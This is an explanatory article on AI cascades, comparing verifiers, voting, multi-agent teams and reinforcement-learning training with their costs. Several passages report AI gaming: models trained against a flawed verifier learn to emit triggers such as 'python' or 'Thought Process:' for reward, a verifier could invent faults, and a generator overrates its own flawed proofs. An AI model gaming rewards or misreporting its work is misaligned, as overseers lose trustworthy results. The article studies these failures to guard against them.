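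If α is low enough, retrying takes little extra computation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the verifier rejects half of all candidates, and at most one in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the program succeeds more than 95% of the time. It uses at most 1,200 attempts and averages fewer than 200. If the rejected half are all wrong, a program that restarted from the beginning after every failure would need about 10³⁰ attempts at the whole task.

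These guarantees cover the worst case, in which later steps never repair an earlier error. They also require everything the program passes on to be correct. If the verifier checks only a step's answer but the program also passes on the reasoning, an unchecked mistake in the reasoning can cause an error in the next call.

Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test the theory. They gave eight models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. For the four DeepSeek models, success on the second problem averaged 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the first, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. The second problem did not depend on the first, so the models can't have gained the 21 points by reusing the first answer. The prompts also gave different instructions, which may explain the gain.

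Checks can also cover several steps at once. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models such checks with methods from the theory of error-correcting codes. If a check confirms that steps 1, 2 and 3 fit together, it clears all three. If it fails, it identifies the faulty step only when other checks have cleared the other two. The theory predicts how many steps will remain unresolved when some models and checks return no answer. It assumes that any answer they return is correct, so it doesn't cover confident mistakes or errors that several models share.

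### Do teams of agents do better than one?

MAKER's calls are identical apart from the step they work on. A more common design divides a task among agents with separate roles. An agent here is a model that works in a loop, using tools and responding to the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and the program joins their outputs without comparing them.
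- In a debating team, all agents exchange findings over several rounds and try to agree.
- In a centrally led team, a lead agent divides the work, checks the results and combines them.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the other agents contact each other.

The latest version of the work covers 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark. The nine models range from small ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements used the same prompts and tools. The table gives the average share of tasks solved. Some of the worst results are calculated from rounded differences.

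| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centrally led) | about 55% (independent) |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% (debating) | about 56% (independent) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% (debating) | about 21% (independent) |
| Software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
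| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centrally led) |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams did much better than one agent only on financial analysis, where the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third assesses the effect on operations. In the PlanCraft benchmark, each action depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall. A centrally led team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although all of them could see the inventory and looking up the recipe took one action. Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change in performance relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

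Kim and colleagues report that they matched the arrangements for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, so each member of a team had fewer to use. The match can't have been exact, because by their own figures the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centrally led teams, with almost the same overall success rate. If the teams used more tokens, their losses are stronger evidence against them, but part of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra computation. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

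### How errors spread in a team

The arrangement affected which errors reached the final answer. The next table shows how often each kind of error occurred.

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Debating | Centrally led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
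| Misunderstandings between agents | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Independent teams corrected almost no errors, because no agent saw another's work. A lead agent that compared the outputs caught many omissions and contradictions. Hybrid teams had the most complicated communication, and misunderstandings between agents rose to 12.4%.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally led teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run, not ratios of failed tasks. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of 1.2. The amplification figure did not predict performance once the statistical analysis included the other measures of coordination.

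The main practical rule from this work is that a team is unlikely to help if one agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but debating teams did slightly better than one agent on the office tasks, where one agent solved 63%. Kim and colleagues call the rule their most robust finding. However, their strictest statistical test supports only the finding that all arrangements do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The effect of adding agents when the single agent is already good did not pass that test. If the rule holds, it now favours single agents on many more tasks than in 2025, because the models have improved so much.

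### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also fail when every part is sound, because no agent tests the parts together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict, so the agents had to balance them. Even treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73, at $500 each, costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

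A team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, missed many more cases than a single agent running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 points lower with two weaker models. On another task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

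Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't intervene in an emergency because others are present. Agents in teams less often ran the complete program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix the problem once they noticed it. The researchers tested this explanation by comparing each arrangement's advantage over the basic team of nine before and after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

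| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both safety measures | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the complete system and could change any file. The safety document was a list of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It seems to have made each programmer more cautious, though it didn't lead to more testing. Using both measures was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 the recommender remained 8 points below the single agent.

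More review did not reliably help, whether it was done by separate reviewers, by programmers who reviewed each other or by the manager, and with or without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chat helped two of the stronger models on the sepsis task but was also unreliable overall.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker on the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were from Anthropic. The model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

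### Which votes are worth checking?

When several agents vote on an answer and a verifier is too expensive to use every time, checking the close votes can be the wrong choice. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows this with an exact calculation. Nine agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a misleading document that all nine have read, makes each agent wrong much more often. A verifier with a 2% error rate can replace the majority's answer.

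The next table compares two strengths of shared failure. A close vote is 5 to 4 or 6 to 3. The last three columns use the same number of checks, on about a quarter of the cases. The error rates for close votes follow from the same model.

| Agent error in a shared failure | Close votes that are wrong | Unanimous votes that are wrong | Final error, checking close votes | Final error, checking at random | Final error, best choice of checks |
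|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

The reversal comes from the unanimous votes. In the 10% of cases with a shared failure, each agent is wrong 90% of the time, so all nine are wrong in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of those cases, which is 3.9% of all cases. In the remaining cases, each agent is right 80% of the time, so all nine are right in 0.8⁹, or 13%, of them, which is 12.1% of all cases. A unanimous vote is therefore wrong about a quarter of the time (3.9 out of 16.0), and the program should check it first.

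The verifier has to be independent of the failure the agents share. If it is always wrong in those cases, perhaps because it reads the same document, checking every vote raises the error rate from 11.6% to 11.8% when the agents' error rate is 80%. Real agents will not follow this simple model exactly, so Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend grading a sample of cases at each margin of victory to find where checks would help most.

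MAKER's voting rule has the same weakness, because it collects extra votes only when answers disagree. If the model makes the same mistake on a step 90% of the time, the first three votes agree on the wrong answer 73% of the time, and the program accepts it without another vote.

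## How does a cascade differ from training a stronger model?

Voting, verifiers, tools and decomposition do not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities. A cascade draws outputs from this fixed distribution and changes which ones the program keeps, whereas training changes the distribution by changing the weights.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.2, ten samples contain at least one right answer 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a cascade with a perfect verifier can return it. But each sample is still right only 20% of the time, however often the cascade has solved the question before. Training might raise p to 0.6. One sample would then be right 60% of the time without a verifier, and ten samples would almost always contain a right answer. However, training on one set of questions can also make the model worse on others,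 which filtering cannot do.

In an idealised case, training is a permanent version of filtering. A common training objective rewards right answers and penalises departures from the original model. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the best solution to this objective. In its simplest form, the new probability of an answer y is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y · exp(r(y)/λ)

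Here r(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The odds of a right answer are therefore multiplied by exp(1/λ), much as a verifier's approval multiplies them by t/f. With λ = 1/3 the factor is about 20, so if p starts at 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1 and p becomes 0.83. If p is exactly zero, it stays zero.

### Training a model on what a cascade keeps

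STaR, the method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning, shows how filtering turns into training. As Dohan and colleagues read it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on a small set of questions that come with answers and written reasoning.
2. Take a larger set that has answers but no reasoning. For each question, sample reasoning and an answer until the answer matches the known one.
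3. If that fails, show the model the known answer and have it write reasoning that leads there.
4. Fine-tune the model on the reasoning from steps 2 and 3.

Dohan and colleagues compare this to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model to the completed data. Here the missing data are the reasoning steps. Step 2 is a small cascade that uses rejection sampling, and at p = 0.2 it takes five attempts on average to find a solution worth keeping.

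STaR's training procedure might also work for tuning other kinds of cascade. A developer could run a program that makes dozens of model calls, keep the outputs that pass its checks, and train the model to produce such outputs in one call. This is a form of distillation, or training one model to imitate the outputs of another model or program. The trained model can also learn the program's mistakes if they pass the checks. STaR checks only the final answer, so some unsound reasoning gets into the training set.

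### Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, or RLVR (the V stands for "verifiable"), also samples answers and checks them, but it learns from failures as well as successes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the term comes from a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the program samples a group of responses, and a verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. Each response then gets a score, called its advantage:

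advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely, in proportion to these scores. If all eight responses have the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. When each response has a 20% chance of being right, all eight are wrong 17% of the time. When the chance is 0.1%, all eight are wrong 99% of the time, so the model learns slowly from questions it almost never solves.

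The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but the update affects every token, including those in the reasoning. If responses that recheck a step end correctly more often, training makes rechecking more common. Through this process, reasoning models came to draft, check and revise within a single call, whereas earlier cascades had used separate calls for these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems in which this kind of training became central.

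Models can probably check their own steps to some extent before reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,048 samples per question from a base model, which had not yet been trained this way. For some of the hardest competition problems, the samples included long, correct solutions in which the model reconsidered its own steps.

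Checks that a model does within a call are also harder to control than checks run outside it. A cascade runs its verifier every time, but a model can skip its own check or accept a faulty draft.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the generator and verifier together

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a proof generator, when prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response, tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers trained the model in several stages to assess itself better.

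Training started with a verifier. Mathematicians scored sampled proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score, with a reward of one minus the difference between the predicted score and theirs.

A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. Part of that gain may reflect analyses that match what the meta-verifier tends to rate highly, rather than better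 analyses.

The generator then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward is

R = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-score) · (meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment)

The accuracy of the self-score is one minus the distance between the self-score and the verifier's score. The next table applies this formula, assuming that the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

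| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator is rewarded for a wrong proof only if it marks the proof as wrong. The best way to get a high reward is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing its response.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to catch, so the verifier needed new training examples. The team produced them with a cascade, in which a program ran many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults they reported. The program then gave the proof the lowest score that enough valid analyses supported. In the last two rounds of training, this cascade replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment. Its weakness is that a flawed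 proof enters the training data labelled as correct if every analysis misses its errors.

In the end, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, and its best results still came from a cascade. For each problem, the program started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it took the 64 highest-scoring proofs and paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The program stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

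Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Huang and Yang's program matched the Olympiad result using general-purpose models with no special training. The two systems used different models and amounts of computation, so this does not show that the training was unnecessary. Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts on 91 of their own problems, and their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. Their own verifier graded the attempts, which favours their model because it was trained to satisfy that verifier.

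### Does training add ability or only make existing answers likelier?

Yue and colleagues compared the coverage of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models passed them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples. In one of their own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 samples fell.

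They concluded that this training makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently and teaches it no new ones. Its base model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples.

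One reply is that coverage includes lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every number of samples up to 1,024.

Rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning that the verifier never checks. Suppose 20% of responses contain sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning reaches it 30% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.42. Responses with sound reasoning average 0.48 above that and the rest average 0.12 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

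The evidence for lucky guessing is mixed. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, and even a few mistaken approvals could matter among 1,024 samples. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 hard GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing also can't explain why the same crossover appeared in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

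Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but argue that this hides real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and measured its coverage on MATH-500. The last column shows the results for their own variant of the training.

| Samples | Base model | After GRPO | After the variant |
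|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 94.8% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

Their explanation is that more training on a problem the model already sometimes solves can't improve coverage at 256 samples, but still concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions. If one of eight attempts is right, each attempt probably has about a 1/8 chance of success, so 256 attempts are almost certain to include a right answer. The variant mostly ignores such problems and trains on those with no success in eight attempts. Stopping training early also helps preserve coverage. On two harder benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut coverage at 256 samples from 75.2% to 70.6%.

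Chen and colleagues also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The new successes don't clearly show new ability, because the base model may have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

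Yang tested whether the crossovers were statistically significant. Across nine published models with the usual limits on response length, only one crossover was, narrowly, and none were after correcting for the number of tests. The length limit matters because base models tend to produce rambling responses that exceed it. On one set of problems, an 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of a base model's responses and 12% of the trained model's, and there was no crossover. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens produced a clear one. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 samples, while two with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss.

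Yang also found that training affects equally hard problems very differently. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The loss of coverage came from 2% to 3% of the problems, on which the trained model settled on a single wrong answer. Small changes in p, the chance that a single attempt is right, can greatly change coverage. With 256 attempts, a problem with p = 0.01 yields at least one right answer 92% of the time, while one with p = 0.0001 does so only 2.5% of the time.

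Two papers from November 2026 still support the view that training mostly reweights existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reports that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that training improves performance on easy problems most, and that learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve while making it forget easier ones. Overall, the evidence suggests that standard training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, adds a few new ones and loses some rare ones. Nearly all of the evidence comes from models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not describe the largest models.

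Rare solutions matter in a cascade because repeated sampling and verifiers can find them. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can erase these solutions. With an exact checker and hundreds of samples, the base model can therefore be the better generator. With only a few samples or a weak verifier, the trained model is usually better because each of its samples is more likely to be correct. Developers should compare the two models' coverage at the number of samples the program will draw.

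### Why copying solutions scales worse than checking them

Distillation extends coverage, but it needs good solutions to copy. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using n training examples when the model may write up to H tokens. A verifier-free method trains the model to copy n correct solutions. A verifier-based method samples n solutions from the model itself and trains it using a verdict on each. A model scores higher for reaching the right answer early, so both methods should teach it to avoid wasted tokens.

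Up to constants and logarithms, they prove that the shortfall from the best achievable performance is

- at least H/√n for any verifier-free method, in the worst case
- at most H/n for a simple verifier-based method

If the amount of data, n, grows in proportion to the number of tokens allowed, H, the first shortfall grows as √H and the second stays roughly constant. Quadrupling both n and H then doubles the gap between the two shortfalls.

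The result requires the base model's correct solutions to vary widely, for instance in length, because varied solutions are hard to imitate and a model that copies them doesn't learn which are efficient. It also requires the base model to have a reasonable chance of producing a solution somewhat better than its own average, so that a verifier can select it. Setlur and colleagues found that the Llama models they tested met both conditions. They also found that best-of-N did better than s1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, over a range of token budgets.

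This is consistent with the finding that distillation raises coverage. The theory covers only expert solutions fairly close to what the base model writes, so it doesn't apply to those from a much stronger teacher. It also counts methods like STaR, which train on retained correct samples, as copying, because they give every retained solution the same weight.

### When the model learns the verifier's mistakes

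If the verifier in a cascade accepts a wrong answer, the error affects only that answer, and the generator doesn't change. If the verifier supplies the reward for training, accepting a wrong answer makes the generator more likely to produce similar ones. The harm depends on whether the verifier's errors are random.

Suppose p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and training exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers. If the verifier's errors are random, each round of training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, or 3, so p rises from 20% to 43%, then 69%, then 87%. If the verifier always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers, p reaches 43% after the first round and stays there, because the verifier accepts every answer the model now gives.

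Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that random errors mostly slow learning, by a factor of about t − f. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30%.

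Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. In another, an LLM judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Such a trigger can spread even if it is rare at first, because it works on every question. On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, a trigger that appears once in a hundred earns ten times as much reward as real solutions.

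A trained model is also harder to repair than a cascade, where a developer can replace the verifier and the fix applies from the next call. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training collapsed unless a trusted verifier supplied the reward on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

### Finding and fixing a faulty step

A cascade records the input and output of every call, so a developer can trace a wrong answer to a step and change only that step. A fault in a trained model is spread over its weights, and retraining to fix it may change other behaviour.

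*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this kind of repair. A developer starts with a simple program, runs it on questions with known answers, and uses a viewer to inspect the calls behind each failure. The developer then improves the step that failed, for instance by splitting it up or adding examples, and repeats the process.

The starting program first picked the most relevant paragraph of a scientific paper, then had text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, answer a question from that paragraph. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions before and after the repairs.

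| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

On the second task, the program often answered that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. Using the viewer, the team traced all 51 of these errors to the first step, which had picked the wrong paragraph. They replaced that step with one that measured how likely the model was to respond that a paragraph lacked the answer. They then added worked examples to the second step, because the answers often left out figures. The repaired program also worked best on the third task, which the team had not designed it for.

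The evidence has limits. The gain on the placebo task is eight papers out of 20, and the 135 answers come from far fewer papers. The score for deciding whether a trial had used a placebo at all rose from 71% to 98%, but a simple keyword search scored 94%. The results also come from a 2022 model that needed help to use a long paper. Reppert and colleagues expected models trained on outcomes to eventually outperform such programs unless the tools for building the programs improved.

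A more basic objection is that visible steps may not show how a model reached its answer. When a model reasons and answers in one call, it may have reached the answer independently of the reasoning it wrote, however plausible that reasoning looks. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably fix this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding right answers ensures neither that the written reasoning influenced the answer nor that another model could reach the same answer from it.

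Using separate calls partly addresses the objection. Reppert and colleagues point out that if one call writes the reasoning and a second call receives nothing else it could use to solve the task, the second call's answer must depend on that reasoning. Many cascades also pass on the original question, so the answer may not depend on the reasoning. A developer can test for this by altering an intermediate result and rerunning the later calls. If the answer never changes, that step had no effect on it. The test doesn't show what happens inside each call, so it can't detect a step that produces a right result for a bad reason.

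## At the same cost, does a cascade or a stronger model do better?

A developer pays for extra training once but pays for a cascade's extra calls on every question, so the cheaper option depends on the number of questions. Suppose a cascade answers a question for 6 cents, and another $10 million of training would produce a model that is just as accurate in a single 1-cent call. Training then saves 5 cents per question and pays for itself after

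$10,000,000 / $0.05 = 200 million questions

At a million questions a day, that takes 200 days, and a better model may come out before then. Most developers rent models whose prices already include a share of the training cost, so they never face this choice directly and instead compare the two options' price per question.

Errors and delay also cost something. The full cost of a question is

price + (1 − accuracy) · L + delay · w

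where L is the harm done by a wrong answer and w is the cost of each second of waiting. If the trained model in the example is also one percentage point more accurate, and a wrong answer costs $10, it saves another 10 cents per question. The break-even volume falls to about 67 million. Delay depends on how the cascade is built. Ten samples drawn at once take only as long as the slowest of them, whereas ten rounds of revision take about ten times as long as one.

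### A small model with search against a larger one

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small Google model, PaLM 2-S*, with one about 14 times larger at equal computation. The larger model answered each competition problem from the MATH benchmark once. The small model used the computation it saved either to revise its answers in sequence or to search for a solution with a step verifier. The team fine-tuned the small model for these tasks because prompting alone did not make models of that period good at them.

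How much the small model can spend depends on how heavily people use the models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes two. Let r be the number of tokens the larger model generates over its lifetime, divided by the number of training tokens. If both models train on the same number of tokens, their total computation is equal when the small model generates k times as many tokens per question, where

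3 + k · r = 14 · (3 + r), so k = 14 + 39/r

With light use (r = 0.1), the small model can generate about 400 times as many tokens per question as the larger one. This factor falls to 53 at r = 1 and to 18 with heavy use (r = 10).

With light use, the small model with extra computation often did better than the larger one. With heavier use, it still did better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on hard ones. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped the small model very little, because coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, grows slowly when the model rarely solves a problem. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 53 attempts have only a 5% chance of including a right answer, and 400 attempts have a 33% chance. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of five, 18 attempts have a 98% chance.

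Snell and colleagues also gained by sorting questions into five levels of difficulty and using the best method for each level. In some cases, this matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. But they measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 samples per question and didn't count that computation. They also gave the larger model no extra computation, so we can't tell from their comparison how well that model could have done with a few samples.

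### DeepSeek V4 Flash and its five attempts

The LLM-as-a-Verifier project had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost open-weight model, make five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and score them. The project reported in 2026 that using the scores to choose an attempt raised the success rate from 79% to 88%, higher than Claude Fable 5's, at about an eleventh of the cost.

The 88% is the accuracy after the verifier selects one of five attempts at each task. Sun and colleagues quote the project's figure as 88.0% ± 0.6%, or about 78 of the 89 tasks. Coverage was higher, with at least one attempt passing on 86 tasks. On 36 tasks, some attempts passed and others failed. The attempts' average accuracy of 79% implies that random choice would get about 20 of these right, and the verifier got about 28. The margin of 0.6 points is only about half a task, so it probably reflects variation from repeating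 the selection on the same attempts. With 89 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 3.4 points, so a narrow lead over another model would be weak evidence of a real difference.

The saving depends on what the one-eleventh cost figure covers. If it covers all five attempts and the scoring, the whole cascade costs one-eleventh as much as Fable 5. If it covers only one attempt, five attempts cost 45% as much as Fable 5, before any scoring.

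Part of the gain may also have been possible without a cascade. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the 31 July version of V4 Flash solved 82.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 by itself. If the project used an earlier version, a routine update achieved about 40% of the improvement with no extra calls. If it used the July version, the difference between 79% and 82.7% probably comes from the software that ran the agent or other test settings.

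Corrections to the benchmark have changed scores by similar amounts. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them in version 2.1 raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, though their ranking hardly changed. A score on 2.1 therefore can't be compared with one on 2.0. The same applies to version 4.0, because Terminal-Bench's rules require everyone to rerun their trials when the set of tasks changes.

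In September, DeepSeek released a successor, V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026), its benchmark results were above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but early outside tests pointed more to good value for money than to a clear lead in ability. Off-peak, a million tokens cost $0.003 for cached input (text the model has recently read), $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices are twice as high.

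The cached rate matters a great deal for agents, which reread the same files and instructions at every step. Suppose an agent reads 10 million cached tokens and 300,000 new ones in each attempt, and writes 100,000. One attempt costs 13.5 cents, and five cost 68 cents. Without the cached rate, a single attempt would cost $1.61, more than twice the cost of five attempts with it.

### Other cheap models with several attempts

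Together AI, which sells access to open models, compared the open model GLM-5.3 with Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per attempt and Fable 5 cost $21.63.

| Attempts | GLM-5.3, coverage | GLM-5.3, cost | Fable 5, coverage | Fable 5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | $3.99 | 69.7% | $21.63 |
| 2 | 81.1% | $7.98 | 77.1% | $43.26 |
| 4 | 87.6% | $15.96 | 84.1% | $86.52 |

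Four attempts by GLM-5.3 cost less than one by Fable 5, but the figures for two and four attempts assume that a correct attempt is always chosen when there is one. If a verifier captured a quarter of the possible gain, as Kwok and colleagues' verifier did on SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.3 would reach about 74% with four attempts, four points above a single attempt by Fable 5. Checking could then cost up to $5.67 per task before the total matched the cost of the Fable 5 attempt. Most of the saving comes from GLM-5.3's lower price, since one attempt by each model gives almost the same accuracy. These results come from a vendor's own test, on a benchmark where its product did well.

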